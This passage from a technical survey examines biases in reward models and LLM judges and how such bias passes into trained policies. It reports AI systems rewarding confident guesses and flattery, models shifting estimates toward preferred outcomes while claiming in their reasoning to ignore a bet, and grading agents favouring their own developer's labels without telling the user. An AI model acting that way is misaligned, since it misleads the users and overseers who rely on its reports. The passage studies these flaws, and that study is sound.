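In another test, a language model changed the style of 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%, and only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the rejected answer became more positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by about 12%. The effect is small, but it works against honesty, because a cheerful answer that evades a question about a car will usually sound more positive than one that describes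 the car's collision.

### Length, and how to remove a bias direction

Newer reward models have different faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, the small architecture also used by the models in SEAL. The first four score at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, with Skywork-Llama-8B in first place. The table shows the size of each bias before any correction.

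| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is padded (points) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Spread in accuracy across list positions (points) | Agreement with a user's wrong answer | Average correlation with model style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 9.4 | 27.7 | 63.3% | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | 30.6 | 17.2 | 43.1% | 0.12 |
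| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | 23.1 | 7.8 | 23.7% | 0.09 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | 22.6 | 10.8 | 58.3% | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | 27.1 | 7.6 | 30.8% | 0.11 |

For the length test, each reward model scored a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem, both a little under 200 words on average. Fein and colleagues then replaced the correct solution with a padded version of about 480 words. An unbiased verifier would be equally accurate both times. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 49.5%, about chance, to 83.7%, so its apparent skill came from the padding. The four newer models did worse on the padded solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

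Penalising or rewarding length can distort a verdict on honesty. A length penalty favours denying a car's repairs over describing them in full, because the denial is shorter, but a length bonus can also favour the denial if it comes with three paragraphs of padding.

Fein and colleagues propose a correction called mechanistic reward shaping, which changes the reward model's internal activity and needs no retraining. It has three steps:

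1. Collect answers that have the feature and matching answers that lack it, such as padded and concise solutions to the same problems. Run them through the reward model and record its internal state at the last token, just before the layer that computes the score. This state is a long list of numbers, h.
2. Average the states for each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents the feature.
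3. For every new answer, measure how far its state extends along p and subtract that part before computing the score: h′ = h − α(p·h)p. With α = 1, the whole component disappears.

An example with two numbers instead of thousands shows the effect. Let p = (0.6, 0.8), and let the score be the first number plus half the second. A concise answer has the state (3, 1) and scores 3.5. A padded version, with a state two units further along p, has (4.2, 2.6) and scores 5.5. Subtracting each state's component along p leaves (1.44, −1.08) in both cases, so both answers score 0.9. This removes the reward for padding, along with the reward for anything else that lies along p.

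Removing the length direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%. Skywork-Llama-8B's two-point gain was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 46.6%, which is the right outcome for a model that had no signal other than length.

The correction seems to do little harm to general quality. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, although the formal test could only rule out a loss of more than five points. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt, which is closer to how a verifier scores a policy's outputs. For this test they computed the length direction from similar prompts. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On a benchmark that adjusts for length, four of the five models picked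 better answers than before, and AllenAI-Llama-8B picked worse ones. The researchers did not train a policy on the corrected scores, so the benefit to a trained model is still a prediction.

### Hedged and vague answers

A chatbot that hasn't seen a car's service record should say that it doesn't know whether the car was in an accident. Current reward models tend to penalise such answers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers to questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning, the reward models' accuracy at ranking them above incorrect answers fell by 22.6 points on average. The result for wrong answers is worse, because doubt is appropriate there. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the confident version in only 0.7% of cases. Training a policy against this score would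 reward it for stating its guesses as facts.

Hedging was one of the easier biases to correct. Removing its direction reduced the average loss of accuracy to less than two points in every model, and raised Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy from 0.7% to 60.2%. After the correction, a reward model still tended to score the direct version higher when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but tended to score the hedged version higher when it had ranked them wrongly, so the correction didn't simply make it favor hedging.

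A related test shows that removing too much can make a reward model worse. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the reward model's highest-scoring label correlated with correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised that correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, presumably because those directions also carried real information about correctness. Removing only half preserved the correlation. A developer would therefore need to tune the strength of removal for each reward model, using answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

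A vague answer makes several broad claims that are hard to check, whereas a hedged one makes a specific claim and admits doubt about it. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that varied vagueness and more than half of those that varied jargon. The researchers suggest that annotators penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. The dealer's "some bodywork", for example, contains nothing untrue. Together with the penalty on hedging, this suggests that reward models may favour answers that sound sure but make few specific claims, although the two studies tested different models and neither tested the combination.

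Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the training data instead of the model's internal state. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the annotator's original preference. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. For list structure, where the models already agreed closely with people, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The added feature is always in the rejected answer, so the models learn to penalize it everywhere and can overcorrect.

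### Agreement with the user

A standard of respect might require a chatbot to take people's views seriously. Annotators who apply it will often choose answers that agree with the user, and a reward model trained on their choices can end up scoring agreement as respect. If a buyer writes "I assume this car has never been in an accident" about a car that has been in one, the reward model could score a reply that falsely agrees above one that corrects the buyer.

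Fein and colleagues tested this with factual questions. They kept only the questions for which a reward model gave the right option the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases, so the suggestion itself must have changed the verdict. The rates for questions about values could be higher or lower, and would be harder to measure because a dispute about what is fair has no agreed right answer.

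People like agreement too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and people picked the more flattering answer about half the time. Reward models picked it at a similar rate but disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of cases. The three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked it about 75% to 85% of the time, so replacing a reward model with an LLM judge could increase the bias toward flattery.

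Neither correction works well here. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction for agreement from Skywork-Qwen-8B, it accepted fewer wrong suggestions on one set of reasoning tasks (16.0%, down from 36.5%), but also far fewer correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong by itself (16.8%, down from 57.0%). After the same change, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted more wrong suggestions on the maths questions (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and far fewer helpful ones (27.6%, down from 96.3%). Training on the altered data of Bharadwaj and colleagues raised disagreement with people about flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%.

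The likely reason is that a reward model represents good and bad agreement in much the same way. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal state whether an answer agreed with a true or a false claim. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, while the same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.0 for length. When the model represents two things so similarly, subtracting a single direction removes both. A verifier can't tell respect from flattery without information about whether the user is right, and correcting the score can't add that information.

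### The order of options and the style of the writer

The order in which options are listed can affect a reward model's judgement. If a salesman asks a chatbot whether he should mention the collision at once, wait until the buyer asks, or say nothing, the order of those options shouldn't change the verdict on the chatbot's answer. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions, and accuracy varied with position in all five models. The variation was greatest for maths questions, which supply the figures in the table, and much smaller for most models on a broad test of academic knowledge. When the options were listed in an ordinary sentence, the newer models generally did better if the correct one came first, while DeBERTa did better if it came last. Removing the position directions cut DeBERTa's spread on the maths questions from 27.7 points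 to 4.3 but left Skywork-Llama-8B's unchanged at about 7.6.

The evidence on style is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under a given language model, compared with the median of nine others. An answer that is unusually probable under one model presumably resembles that model's own writing. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1. The largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That corresponds to about 14% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers.

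Fein and colleagues read this as a reward for familiar style. However, the measure doesn't hold quality constant, and all five reward models favoured text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. Perhaps that model writes better answers than most of the others, which would justify some of the correlation. If the effect comes mainly from style, two chatbots could make the same honest disclosure and get different scores, and a policy built from the same base model as its verifier might earn reward just by sounding like the verifier. (Base models also differ in the values they favour, which is a separate problem.) The researchers expect no simple fix, because style is mixed up with content and varies from prompt to prompt.

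### Who seems to be speaking

A verdict on fairness is unreliable if it changes with the speaker's apparent identity. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* by adding short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of answers. They trained their own reward models, some on Reddit threads, with upvotes used as a proxy for preferences, and some on Anthropic's comparisons.

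Kumar and colleagues built a reward model from Llama 2 7B and trained it on Reddit's legal advice. They had it compare two versions of the same answer that differed only in their prefix, where an unbiased model would favour each version half the time. The model favoured the "woman" version over the plain answer in 98.8% of cases, and over the "man" version in about 90%. They also measured how prefixes changed accuracy. When only the worse answer began with "I am a woman.", accuracy fell 18 points from 79%. On threads about human resources, a "man" prefix on the better answer and a "woman" prefix on the worse one reduced accuracy to 47%, which is below chance.

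The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit threads tended to favour "I am black." over "I am white.", while models trained on Anthropic's data generally did the reverse and gave the plain answer the best or nearly the best scores. The base models had different biases before this training, but those trained on the Reddit data ended up with similar ones. This is good evidence that most of the bias came from the comparisons rather than the base models.

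Few real answers open with these prefixes, and Kumar and colleagues present them as a diagnostic tool. The results still show a failure on honesty as well as fairness. A chatbot that says "I am a woman" is making a false claim about itself, so a verifier should favour the answer without the prefix, but the models trained on Reddit favoured the answer with it.

To correct the bias, the researchers added three copies of each comparison to the training data, with randomly chosen prefixes and the original verdict. The prefixes then had much less effect on accuracy, the "man" and "woman" versions scored about equally, and the plain answer scored higher than both. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though by less. This method suits features that should never affect the verdict, so it wouldn't suit agreement with the user, which is sometimes right.

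Dialect can identify a speaker even when the text doesn't state who they are. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rule-based programs to translate 1,843 benchmark comparisons from White Mainstream English into African American Language, and ran 17 reward models on both versions. All 17 matched the benchmark's preferred answers less often on the translated texts, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

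A small average effect can include serious individual errors. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN. When Mire and colleagues changed the grammar by translating the exchange out of mainstream English, the same model scored the answer with the PIN higher.

It is less clear whether reward models also penalise the dialect itself. All 17 scored answers in mainstream English higher than machine translations of them into African American Language. But Mire and colleagues also tested texts that people had written in African American Language and others had put into mainstream English. On these, nine models scored the African American Language version significantly higher, and only six the mainstream one. Awkward machine translation may therefore explain part of the first result, since the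 output of one translation program was rated only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The second test is also limited, because its texts had no prompts and reward models normally score responses to prompts.

Preference training doesn't seem to remove the policy's prejudice about dialect either. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B with several preference methods, one of which used a reward model from Mire and colleagues' set of 17. They measured which character traits the policy associated with speakers of African American English when given only their words. The overall pattern barely changed under any method.

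For models trained with DPO, researchers have to look for such biases in the policy itself. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more often models wrote negatively about transgender and nonbinary people than about men and women. For Llama 13B, the gap grew from 3.9 percentage points in the base model to 12.3 after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then to 13.1 after DPO. Applying DPO directly to the base models narrowed the gap in three of four cases, so the result depended heavily on which model preference training started from.

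## Whose values does a reward model carry?

Two reward models trained on identical comparisons can still rank values differently, because the language models they were built from had different biases. Developers usually pick a base model for its performance, so its biases can enter the reward without anyone choosing them. The most thorough evidence comes from Christian and colleagues, who used the agency and communion word lists described earlier to compare reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

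### Scoring every one-word answer

Their method is exhaustive token search. A researcher gives a reward model a prompt that calls for a one-word answer, has it score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, and sorts the tokens by score. The researcher doesn't have to guess which answers to try and is certain to find the highest-scoring token. This is impractical for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token answers.

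*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, introduced the method on ten leading reward models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, one Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and one Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across the ten models, base model explained about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

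Christian and colleagues later measured this in ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3. They had each model score 263 agency and communion words as replies to each of the 54 prompts. Scoring only these words saved compute, since every token needs its own pass through the model. The researchers then compared the median rank of each group of words. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models differ in values.

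The averages of the two families differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random result from a Llama-based model would favour agency more than a random result from a Gemma-based one about 61% of the time, so the families overlap a good deal. The difference is easier to see at the top of the ranking, which matters most in training. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, so they favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based models.

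The results for the moral foundations list were less clear. With positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they may reflect how the models score the words themselves rather than the values the words describe.

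This comparison of ten models can't, on its own, separate the effect of the base model's family from the effects of size or training recipe. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and several models share a developer.

### The same split in the base models

If reward models inherit the split, it should already exist before any preference training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns found in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and communion nouns lower than Gemma did, and the pattern again reversed for negative prompts. The pretrained versions of both models showed the same pattern, which places its origin in pretraining, though the study doesn't trace it to any particular training text.

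They also found a way to express the difference between two language models as a reward. When a developer trains a policy against a reward r with a KL penalty, the ideal result has a known form:

π_trained(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

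r(x, y) = (1/β) · [log π_trained(y|x) − log π_start(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

DPO relies on the same identity, which works for almost any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. For example, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw difference in logarithms exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.02 and Llama gives it 0.20. The difference is 2.3. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ gets 9.2, although no user would see it from either model. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by the token's average probability under the two models, p and q:

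weighted log-ratio = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.25, and the junk token scores almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience" or "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, all ten words came out at the top of the ranking.

For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models tested, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. These results show that the split is one of the largest differences between the families on this prompt, and not just something the word lists were built to find. They don't independently confirm the split, because the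 scores come from the models' own probabilities, as in the noun comparison.

### How much preference data wears the difference down

To control for the confounds in the leaderboard comparison, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference comparisons, settings and loss for both. In the main run, they used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps, and ran a full token search on each copy.

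The gap was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the next few, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, without closing completely. The two models moved toward each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "compromises" and lowered "decision".

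The researchers then varied the source and amount of data. The source made little difference, but the amount mattered.

| Reward models compared | Comparisons used in training | Agency–communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains, but shrinks with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | About 106,000 | Largely mitigated |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | Up to about 106,000 | Does not close |
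| Llama and Gemma, trained by other researchers with a modified method | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The Skywork collection has fewer than the roughly 100,000 comparisons that seem necessary to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma, so many of the open reward models trained on it probably still carry some of their base model's leaning. The 100,000 figure is only a rough guide, because each condition tested one trained model per base, using only the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

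A reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others did not narrow at all during training on the Skywork data, and if anything it widened.

The pair trained on more than 630,000 comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems, because its developers added a term to the training objective that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that this term could easily preserve the base model's values too. The pair shows that training on a large amount of data doesn't always remove those values, but it doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would fail to remove them under ordinary training.

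### From one-word scores to a trained policy

A verifier normally grades paragraphs, so one-word answers are unusual input for it. When *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) gave LLM judges one-word stances, such as "Agree", on questions without a consensus, the judges scored them very low, apparently because there was so little to assess. There is some evidence that the preferences seen with one-word answers persist in longer ones. The 2025 paper on token search used search techniques from jailbreaking research to find near-optimal answers of several tokens, up to nine in one case, and the same kinds of preference appeared, though nine tokens is still much shorter than a normal reply.

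The difference might matter when, for example, a buyer asks the used-car dealer's chatbot whether to spend his savings on a sports car that his family opposes. One honest answer would stress that the decision is his, and another would suggest that he talk to his family first. A Llama-based reward model might prefer the first answer and a Gemma-based one the second, though none of these studies tested a case like this.

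The effect on a trained policy is also an inference. Christian and colleagues write that the bias will show up in language models trained against these scores, but they report no policy trained against any of the reward models, even in the appendices. The only language model they trained was the copy of Gemma that favors authority, and they trained it on example answers. The inference is reasonable because training moves policies toward high-scoring answers, but the size of the effect is unknown.

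The closest evidence on policies comes from *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which followed open language models through preference training. It used a model of polite speech from cognitive science to estimate how the language models weighed competing aims. The balance between these aims shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had a more persistent effect than the feedback data or the training method. That fits the inheritance account, but a policy starts out with its base model's values, so they could persist even under a neutral reward. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one policy against a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that had learned from the same comparisons.

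### Which groups' opinions the scores match

Opinion surveys offer a more direct approach because they record which people hold which views. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tests seven open reward models on survey questions. Most of the analysis uses OpinionQA, which contains 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

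A reward model gives scores, not survey answers, so Elle had each one score every option and converted the scores into shares:

share of option A = exp(r(A)) / (sum of exp(r) over all options)

Suppose a reward model gives "agree", "neither" and "disagree" the scores 2, 1 and 0, which convert to shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, while a group of people answered 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance between the two distributions is how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the largest possible move. Here the distance is 0.14, so the alignment is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86.

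By this measure, the seven reward models best matched people from the American South with lower formal education. They matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well, but matched people in some religious groups or with more extreme political views relatively badly. The order of the groups was similar from one reward model to the next, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and almost random for citizenship (0.05).

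There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, absolute alignment depends on the spread of a reward model's scores. Doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the same order of preference but lowers the alignment from 0.86 to 0.72. Differences in spread may explain some of the wide range Elle found on a second dataset, PRISM, where alignment with all respondents ran from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. Second, a reward model that barely distinguishes between the options produces nearly equal shares, which best match the most divided groups. Several such models would rank the groups in the same order without favouring anyone's opinions. Comparing the results with a program that gives every option the same score would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for this effect.

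Elle also tested for stereotypes, and the results show that good performance on one bias benchmark doesn't necessarily carry over to another. A reward model called UltraRM did well on BBQ, which asks questions such as which of two people planted a bomb, sometimes about a text that doesn't contain the answer. On StereoSet, where the options are a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence, UltraRM preferred the stereotype for every demographic group.

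The last experiment tested whether describing a person in the prompt, for example as someone born female, would steer the reward models. It used three kinds of prompt and 180 demographic groups. The effects were statistically significant but tiny (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most reward models matched the target group better without the description. On StereoSet, steering made two reward models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely.

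This seems to conflict with Ghate and colleagues' finding that the best verifiers chose far more accurately when the prompt contained a user's values. But a demographic label gives far less information than a list of values, since people of the same sex or income bracket disagree about most political questions, so even an ideal verifier would change its scores only a little. Elle also collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may follow such prompts better.

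### Truthfulness training and political lean

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers could avoid political lean by rewarding only truth. Earlier work had found that language models moved to the left during fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning usually aims at helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, it was unclear which of the three was responsible.

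Researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest model had the strongest left-leaning bias, but the three also differed in their training data.

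Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and four datasets: one drawn from Wikipedia, one of science questions, one of questions that tend to elicit false answers, and one of simple facts written by language models. They found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. The reward models still leaned left in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

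Style was another possible cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a reward model could learn to mark down both. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that used only three-word sequences. It reproduced the lean on the machine-written facts but not on the other three datasets, so style explains at most part of the result.

The lean also varies by topic. The ordinary reward models scored left-leaning statements about climate change roughly 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones, but scored right-leaning statements about taxation about 0.1 points higher than left-leaning ones. These figures are sums of coefficients from the study's regression. The truth-trained reward models favoured left-leaning statements about labour unions and right-leaning statements about the death penalty.

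The lean on labour unions is much harder to defend as accuracy than the lean on climate change. A statement that treats warming as serious fits the science better than one that plays it down, whereas disagreements about unions are mostly about values. A reward model that favours one side on unions after training on plain facts has learned something other than truth.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from pretraining. That would fit their results, but all of the truth-trained reward models in the 2024 study were built on Pythia, so it can't show whether another base model would lean differently. GPT-3.5 could also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively, which would make almost any reward model look left-leaning.

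Later work has mostly examined language models, not reward models. *Large Means Left* (2025) also found that models with more parameters lean further left, and found no significant effect of a model's country of origin. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies and reports a mild to strong left-leaning bias in most leading models on polarised topics, though some studies found right-leaning stances on particular issues.

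The word "inevitability" looks too strong in light of *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. A language model scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Liberal argumentation and conservative argumentation are separate criteria, so the researchers could raise the weight of one and lower the other by the same amount. They fine-tuned three open language models on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The models became more conservative as weight shifted from liberal to conservative argumentation, including on political topics left out of the training data, and their harmfulness hardly changed.

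This is direct evidence that a reward's political lean can reach a policy. But the lean was deliberate, and the models learned from selected answers rather than through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of an accidental lean would reach the policy. It does show an advantage of written criteria, because a developer can find and change the criterion weight responsible for a lean. An ordinary reward model has no such weights to inspect. When Gaebler and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on labels with a gender bias, the models largely reproduced it, while the criteria-based reward passed on much less.

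The measurement used a language model to judge political lean, and that judge may misplace the centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges whose own answers ranged from the left to the right of the models it tested. The judges agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91), but they gave a balanced answer an average score of 15.5, compared with 50 for a clearly left-leaning control answer and −62 for a clearly right-leaning one. The answer may not have been quite balanced, or the judges' centre may be off. Either way, a measured shift in lean is easier to trust than a claim that a model is neutral.

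### When a judge's own values colour its verdicts

Judges with different politics can thus recognise a political lean in much the same way and still disagree about which answer is better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared the verdicts of 21 LLM judges on pairs of answers, both on individual attributes and overall. It excluded two judges that mostly reacted to the order of the answers. Among the other 19, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attributes when they picked the same winner and on 85.9% when they picked different ones. On one pair of answers about home workouts, the judges agreed about the attributes but split 8 to 11 on the winner. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how much weight each judge gives to each attribute, and those weights are a fair description of the judge's values.

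A judge has to weigh attributes when asked which answer is better, but doing so is a fault when the question has nothing to do with values. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looks for this fault. It defines value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer against the user's stated or implied wishes.

In one task, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of some quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a threshold, money goes to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In a second version the causes trade places. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when the prompt doesn't mention a bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. Bias is then:

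bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

About 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered the good donation, for a score of about 0.8. For GPT-5.6, 58% did, for a score of 0.16. Claude models often revised an estimate step by step until it would trigger the good donation, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet.

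Because the user has hinted at a preferred answer, the model may be pleasing the user rather than following its own values. Betley and colleagues tried a version in which the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity. Claude models still leaned toward the user, but less than before, so a wish to please probably explains part of the effect. The bias was also at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked, so it seems unlikely to reflect a deep moral commitment.

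Other tasks give no such hint. When a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. These differences are not a ranking of the models' honesty, because a model with no preference for its developer would show no bias whether or not it was honest, and the researchers developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude first.

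In one experiment that tested graders directly, Betley and colleagues generated four answers to each question with a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and randomly labelled them as the work of four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. They then asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to choose the best answer from a file that contained the labels. An unbiased grader would choose each label 25% of the time.

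Claude Code and Codex both favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models, which could simply be a shortcut. On ordinary chat questions, each also favoured answers labelled with its own company's stronger model over those labelled with the competitor's. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%, while Codex treated the two labels equally. The agents' separate ratings of the models' abilities didn't explain these preferences. In the 250 runs per agent on each dataset, neither agent told the user that the labels had affected its choice.

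Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. A developer who uses an LLM judge as a verifier can therefore prevent this bias by hiding who wrote each answer, at least if the writing style doesn't reveal the author.

The grading experiment tested only company labels, so we can only infer that a judge's moral or political values distort its grades in the same way. The estimation task makes this plausible. Just as the models adjusted their giraffe counts, a judge could mark an answer as more accurate because it supports an outcome the judge prefers. Researchers could test this by giving a judge equally accurate answers that favour different causes and asking it to grade only their accuracy. If the bias appeared, hiding a column wouldn't fix it,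 because the feature that triggers it would be part of the answer being graded.

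## How does a verifier's error pass into the policy?

How much a biased score changes a language model's answers depends on the size of the bias, the weight of the KL penalty, and how often the model gave the favoured answer before training. For an idealised training run, a short formula combines all three.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The standard training objective, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write it, is the average reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt:

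objective = (average of r(y) over the policy's answers) − λ · KL(policy ‖ base)

Here r(y) is the verifier's score for answer y, base(y) is the answer's probability before training, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(policy(y) / base(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy and base distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the policy that maximises this objective, start from a guess:

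target(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ · log(target(y) / base(y)) + λ · log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels base(y) and leaves:

objective = λ · log Z − λ · KL(policy ‖ target)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence can't fall below zero, so the objective is highest when the policy equals the target. The best policy is therefore proportional to base(y) · exp(r(y)/λ). Christian and colleagues used the same formula but wrote β for 1/λ.

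Real training only approximates this optimum, because it uses a limited sample of answers and stops after a limited number of steps. The formula still shows which answers the reward favours and how strongly.

### How a bias multiplies

Now split the score into the answer's true value and the verifier's bias, r(y) = v(y) + b(y). For two answers A and B, the constant Z drops out and the formula gives their odds after training:

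policy(A) / policy(B) = base(A) / base(B) × exp((v(A) − v(B))/λ) × exp((b(A) − b(B))/λ)

Suppose the used-car dealer's chatbot can describe the collision in a paragraph or in a list. The two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model gives the list one extra point (b = 1). At λ = 0.5, the odds of a list become exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, so its share rises from 50% to 88%. At λ = 0.2, the odds become 148 to 1, and its share rises to 99.3%. The chatbot would then almost never write a paragraph, though no single answer would look wrong.

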